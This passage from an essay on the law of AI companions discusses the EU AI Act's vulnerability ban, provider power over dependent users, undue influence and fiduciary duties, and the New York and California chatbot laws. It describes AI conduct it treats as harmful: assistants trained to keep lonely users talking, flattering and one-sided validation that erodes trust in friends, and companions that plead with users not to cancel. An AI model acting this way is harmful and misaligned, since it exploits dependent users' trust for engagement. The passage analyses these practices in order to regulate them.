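The EU's AI Act uses the group definition. Alongside its ban on manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Both bans use the same tests for distorted behaviour and significant harm, but under Article 5(1)(b) an authority doesn't have to prove that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's reason is that people in these groups are already less able to make such decisions and protect themselves.

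Under the Commission's guidelines, the article covers only people in the three categories, even though it refers to "any" vulnerability, and their susceptibility must come from belonging to one of them. Social or economic situations include extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and can be temporary, such as a period of unemployment or heavy debt. The guidelines expressly exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning seems to exclude bereavement.

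The reason is weak by itself, since anyone may also lose a job or become disabled. A better argument for a closed list is that companies face very high fines for breaking the ban, so they need to know in advance whom it protects, and they can't easily know who is lonely.

The list produces some odd results. Its age category covers older people as well as children, because some older people have reduced cognitive capacity. If the retired man with one confidant has become easier to mislead with age, an assistant that exploits this could break the law. If he is lonely but mentally sharp, he is probably no better protected than a lonely man of fifty.

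Acquired dependence isn't on the list either. It could most plausibly be included as a disability, which the Commission describes as covering long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, keep people from taking a full part in society. A user whose dependence had become a lasting disorder might qualify, but one who just found it hard to stop would not. Even for the first user, the article might not cover the months in which the assistant made them dependent, because it bans exploiting a vulnerability but not creating one.

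For children, the Commission instead treats dependence as a harm. One of its examples is a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children, distorting their understanding of real relationships. It also says a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

A system that exploited an adult's loneliness could still break the ban on manipulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that both bans have a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. In one of the Commission's examples, a companion designed to seem human and keep users engaged is lawful under these bans if it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

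In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to change the AI Act's list of bans. Several organisations and individuals had raised AI companions, and others had raised addictive design. The Commission answered that existing bans cover the worst cases, proposed no change, and promised to monitor both issues. It had little experience to draw on, since the rules on enforcing the bans would not apply until August 2026.

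WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul defended a state law on AI companions by pointing to "a time of unprecedented loneliness". A legislature can respond to loneliness without identifying lonely people if its rules apply to everyone who uses a certain kind of product.

### What makes the provider more powerful

A provider's power over a user comes partly from knowledge. Someone who confides in an assistant every night for a year may reveal their debts, fears and the state of their marriage, while learning nothing about how the provider trains its model. The provider also controls how the assistant behaves and can suddenly change or withdraw it, which sometimes distresses users. The user can write instructions for the assistant but can't retrain it or keep the old version.

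Dorri and Zwick describe memory as a separate source of power. They define "memory power asymmetry" as an imbalance in which one party is far better able to record, retain, retrieve and integrate their shared history. This differs from an ordinary gap in information, such as a car dealer's knowledge of a hidden fault, because the user was present for everything in the record but has forgotten most of it.

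Dorri and Zwick suggest four ways in which this could become power:

1. The system can choose which episodes to bring up. It might remind a user of the evening a friend cancelled and not of the apology.
2. It can shape the story of what happened, because a written record seems more reliable than a person's recollection.
3. The user can come to need the system's memory, while the system doesn't need theirs.
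4. The record gradually becomes a map of the user's weak points.

In one of Dorri and Zwick's examples, an AI financial adviser reminds a user that they regretted last year's impulsive January purchases. The reminder is helpful, but it also puts the system in charge of recounting their shared history. Dorri and Zwick argue that this imbalance exists even if the provider never abuses it, because users who know that the system remembers everything may censor themselves or rely on it more.

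The paper is conceptual and has no data. Its propositions are guesses for others to test, such as the idea that memory improves wellbeing up to a point and then reduces it. It also often describes AI memory as a nearly complete record, whereas the systems that Bensal and colleagues tested tended to drop corrections. A faulty memory could be worse for the user than an accurate one, especially if the user trusts it more than their own memory.

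The remaining part is the cost of leaving. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson, on whose theory Dorri and Zwick draw, proposed that one party's power equals the other's dependence:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

A's power over B rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. If the retired man stops using his assistant, he loses his only confidant, while the provider loses perhaps $20 a month. An office worker who uses the same assistant to tidy spreadsheets could easily switch to a competitor's. The provider controls the model equally in both cases but has much more power over the retired man.

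### What users control

Users have more control over an assistant than over most powerful people in their lives. They start the conversation, choose the subject, and can ask the assistant to argue with them. They can also close the app at any point, and nobody will shout at them, dock their pay or stop speaking to them. Users also have some advantage in knowledge, because the assistant has only what they type and can't check whether their account of an event is accurate.

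Some people deliberately give an assistant authority, like the translator who has thought about it and prefers to let one run her calendar. Others exercise authority over one, like the users who ordered Claude to call them "Master". Not all of these relationships should be treated as domination by the provider.

These facts limit the provider's responsibility but don't remove it. A driver steers a car, but that doesn't excuse a manufacturer whose cars pull to the left. A user's steering can even make the problem worse, if the user drops a subject whenever the assistant objects.

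A user who can end a conversation may also still find themselves unable to leave the relationship. The retired man ends his conversation every night and returns the next evening. Someone who asks for firm instructions has not agreed to instructions that serve somebody else's interests. The translator wanted an assistant to protect her time, so she would have good reason to object if it steered her towards the provider's paying partners.

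### Undue influence, loyalty and fair dealing

Courts and legislatures already have ways of dealing with unequal relationships. In English law, a court can set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained through undue influence over another. The weaker party usually has to show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives such as friendship don't account for it. The court will then infer undue influence unless the stronger party shows that the weaker party decided freely, for example after getting independent advice.

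If a user paid a companion app $30,000 for virtual gifts, this model would require the provider to show that the user decided freely. A careful provider would refer anyone about to spend that much to an independent adviser. One advantage of the model in cases of gradual influence is that the user doesn't have to identify the sentence that persuaded them.

It fits the trust example badly because a $20 subscription is not a suspicious transaction that needs explaining, and a court can order a company to return money but cannot restore a lost friendship. Claims can also fail because of delay. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given her property to the head of a religious sisterhood whose rules restricted outside advice. The court accepted that she had been influenced, although the superior had kept nothing for herself, but the woman lost because she had waited about six years after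 leaving to claim. People who recognise cumulative harm only years later would often face the same difficulty.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor, owes loyalty to the person they act for. They must avoid conflicts of interest and may not profit from the position without consent. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's sensitive data as "information fiduciaries". An AI provider with this duty couldn't train an assistant to keep lonely people talking so long that they lose sleep, or use what they confide to sell them things. The duty would apply to the design of the product, so nobody would have to find a harmful reply to show a breach.

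Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. A solicitor also knows which matter she is handling, whereas an assistant might help someone with cooking, a divorce and grief in one evening. Loyalty means serving a person's interests, which may differ from their wishes. A provider would have to decide what those interests are, and this raises the worry about paternalism again. A duty of loyalty also does little about honest mistakes, because English courts treat carelessness and disloyalty as separate wrongs.

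Consumer protection law applies even without a relationship of trust. EU law bans misleading and aggressive business practices, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision about a transaction. The European Commission adds that consumer law doesn't require significant harm. A provider would have to describe its assistant honestly and could not have an AI companion beg users to stay when they try to cancel.

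Consumer law fits poorly with the decisions that matter most here, such as whether to phone a friend, because they aren't transactions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is also a poor standard for a product that adapts to one person, because a message that would leave most people unmoved may work on that user. American states are now testing how far such laws reach. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

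Each model therefore suits a different part of the problem. Consumer law is a sensible minimum for every provider, and the rules on undue influence can deal with large payments. A limited duty of loyalty comes closest to capturing what is wrong in the trust example. It is easiest to justify for a provider that invites people to confide in its product, because that provider has asked for their trust.

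### The companion chatbot laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws about chatbots. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes California's SB 243 as fairly similar to New York's first law on AI companions, with some differences in their rules on notices and minors. The table also includes New York's newer law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026.

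| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors | A protocol for suicidal thoughts, notices, annual reports |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Users of AI companions | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, notices that the user isn't talking to a human |
| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Under-18s, and people whose age the company hasn't checked | A ban on a dozen "unsafe" features |

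Article 47 defines an AI companion narrowly. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the system must simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, efficiency or technical help. A general-purpose assistant that waits for the user to raise the quarrel might therefore not count.

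The notices do little about gradual harm. When an interaction begins, a provider must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. It must tell them again every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who talks for twenty minutes every evening will get 365 notices a year and never reach the three-hour mark. They probably already knew that the assistant wasn't human, but they may not know that it has taken their side every time.

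Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under Article 47. California lets injured users sue and will require annual reports starting in July 2027. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* says these reports will cover companies' suicide protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports won't cover whether users are becoming isolated.

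Article 48 deals much more directly with small behaviours. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), forbids flattery and sycophancy towards minors and claims to be a friend or an authority figure. It also bans unprompted questions about feelings and encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from others. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that the bill covers many chatbots not marketed as companions. Companies can be fined up to $25,000 per violation.

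The law doesn't define sycophancy, however. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Praise for a child's poem, for example, might be flattery or good teaching. The ban also applies to features of an interaction "at any point", which covers a flattering remark more clearly than a long omission. An assistant that never asked a girl how her friend saw their quarrel might not have written anything the law forbids.

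Article 48 also bars an assistant from using what a minor said about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This should stop one evening's grievance from affecting the next evening's reply. But if a boy mentions every few days for a month that he skipped a meal, an assistant that followed the rule literally couldn't connect his remarks.

California added a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could examine long histories of use, so this approach may address gradual harm better than a list of forbidden features, if the assessments cover more than single replies. Neither this law nor Article 48 would help the bereaved man much, because he is an adult.

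### Forty replies from four speakers

Unequal power could count in two different ways. It could make the same harm worse, or it could lower the degree of fault needed to hold someone responsible for that harm. To compare them, suppose the user who asks about trust hears forty validating replies in a year, in the same words every time. In the invented model of simple addition, these raise the user's distrust from 10% to about 45%, and the user loses one good friend. The replies come from one of four speakers:

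- a second friend, who is kind, busy and hears only one side
- a therapist whom the user pays and sees regularly
- an assistant whose provider trained it to keep people talking
- an assistant whose provider trained it for accuracy and tested it carefully, but missed a fault that appears only in long histories

Losing the friend is not a greater loss because the therapist caused it. If someone could restore only one of the four lost friendships, they would have no reason to choose the therapist's client over the others, because each user has lost the same thing. The client may also feel betrayed or give up on therapy, but we can count those as separate harms. If we then added extra weight for the therapist's power, we would count them twice.

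A better idea is that power lowers the degree of fault needed to hold someone responsible for a harm. The kind friend was probably careless, since asking what the other person had said would have taken ten seconds. Still, few people would think she owed the user more than an apology. We would hold her responsible for the lost friendship if she had realised that she might be wrecking it and carried on. The same carelessness would be a serious failing in a therapist.

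Power and a promise of competence can each lower the fault needed. The difference between the therapist and the kind friend could come from the therapist's training and promise of competence rather than from power, so the two need separate tests. Suppose the friend also owns the user's flat, reads their post and decides who may visit. Her careless one-sidedness now seems much more serious, even though she has promised nothing. A therapist whose client could easily leave, meanwhile, still has to be competent.

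| Speaker | Power over the user | Least fault needed for responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Slight | Recklessness | Not responsible for the lost friendship |
| Therapist | Considerable | Negligence | Responsible |
| Assistant trained for engagement | Considerable | Negligence | Provider responsible |
| Assistant trained for accuracy | Considerable | Negligence | Provider not to blame, but must fix the fault once it knows |

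The provider of the engagement-trained assistant chose a hidden aim that conflicted with the user's interests. If the provider never checked how this affected people who confided in the assistant every week, it was at least negligent. The other provider took reasonable care and still made a mistake.

It seems better to require negligence for compensation as well as for blame. Manufacturers can be liable for defective toasters whatever care they took, and the same rule could apply to AI providers, who could spread the cost over all their customers, whereas the user bears the loss alone. That is a strong argument for strict liability for physical dangers. But strict liability for advice about quarrels might lead providers to stop discussing personal matters at all, which would leave the bereaved man with no one to talk to on some evenings.

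In Hand's test, vulnerability raises the probability or size of the loss, so a reasonable provider would take more care. The provider's control over the system also often makes precautions less burdensome. The same model serves the office worker and the retired man, so the provider can't set a different standard of fault for each user. It should design for the most dependent users it can reasonably foresee.

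### Stigma and profiling

Special protection can insult the people it is for. Many older people would resent a law that associates their age with reduced cognitive capacity, and one of the companion users Eom and colleagues interviewed felt stigmatised when ChatGPT became cautious. Protection can also exclude people. Medical researchers long treated pregnant women as a vulnerable group and left them out of drug trials, so doctors had little evidence about which medicines were safe for them. The industry group Tech:NYC similarly argues in Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) that Article 48 shouldn't cut children off from tools that help them learn.

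Protecting vulnerable people may also require identifying them. A provider that searched its conversations for grief would create the kind of record of users' weak points that worries Dorri and Zwick. Even age checks affect adults, who must prove their age under Article 48 if they don't want the restricted version. The law limits the intrusion by requiring companies to delete the data immediately and offer at least one method that doesn't depend on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

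Whether a provider needs to identify vulnerable users depends largely on what a precaution costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution would save one in 1,000 ordinary users and one in 100 bereaved users from a $5,000 loss. It would be worth $5 per ordinary user and $50 per bereaved user, or $7.25 on average if 5% of users are bereaved. A yearly phone call costing $30 would be worthwhile only for bereaved users, so the provider would have to know who they are. Training the assistant to ask about the other person's side of a quarrel might cost $2 per user, so it would be worthwhile for everyone.

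Precautions that impose little burden can apply to all users, without profiling them or labeling anyone as vulnerable. They include not training for engagement and letting people see and delete what the assistant remembers. People could switch off any extra questions the assistant asks as a precaution. This approach also fits the relational idea of vulnerability, since anyone may come to depend on an assistant and nobody can say in advance who will.

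For more burdensome help, the provider can let users identify themselves as needing it. The bereaved man could tell the assistant that his wife has died and ask it to point out if he stops talking about seeing his children. Some people who most need this help will never ask for it, and detecting suicidal messages will still involve some monitoring of everyone. But the man would decide what the assistant watches for, and he could tell it to stop when he no longer wanted to be treated as a widower.
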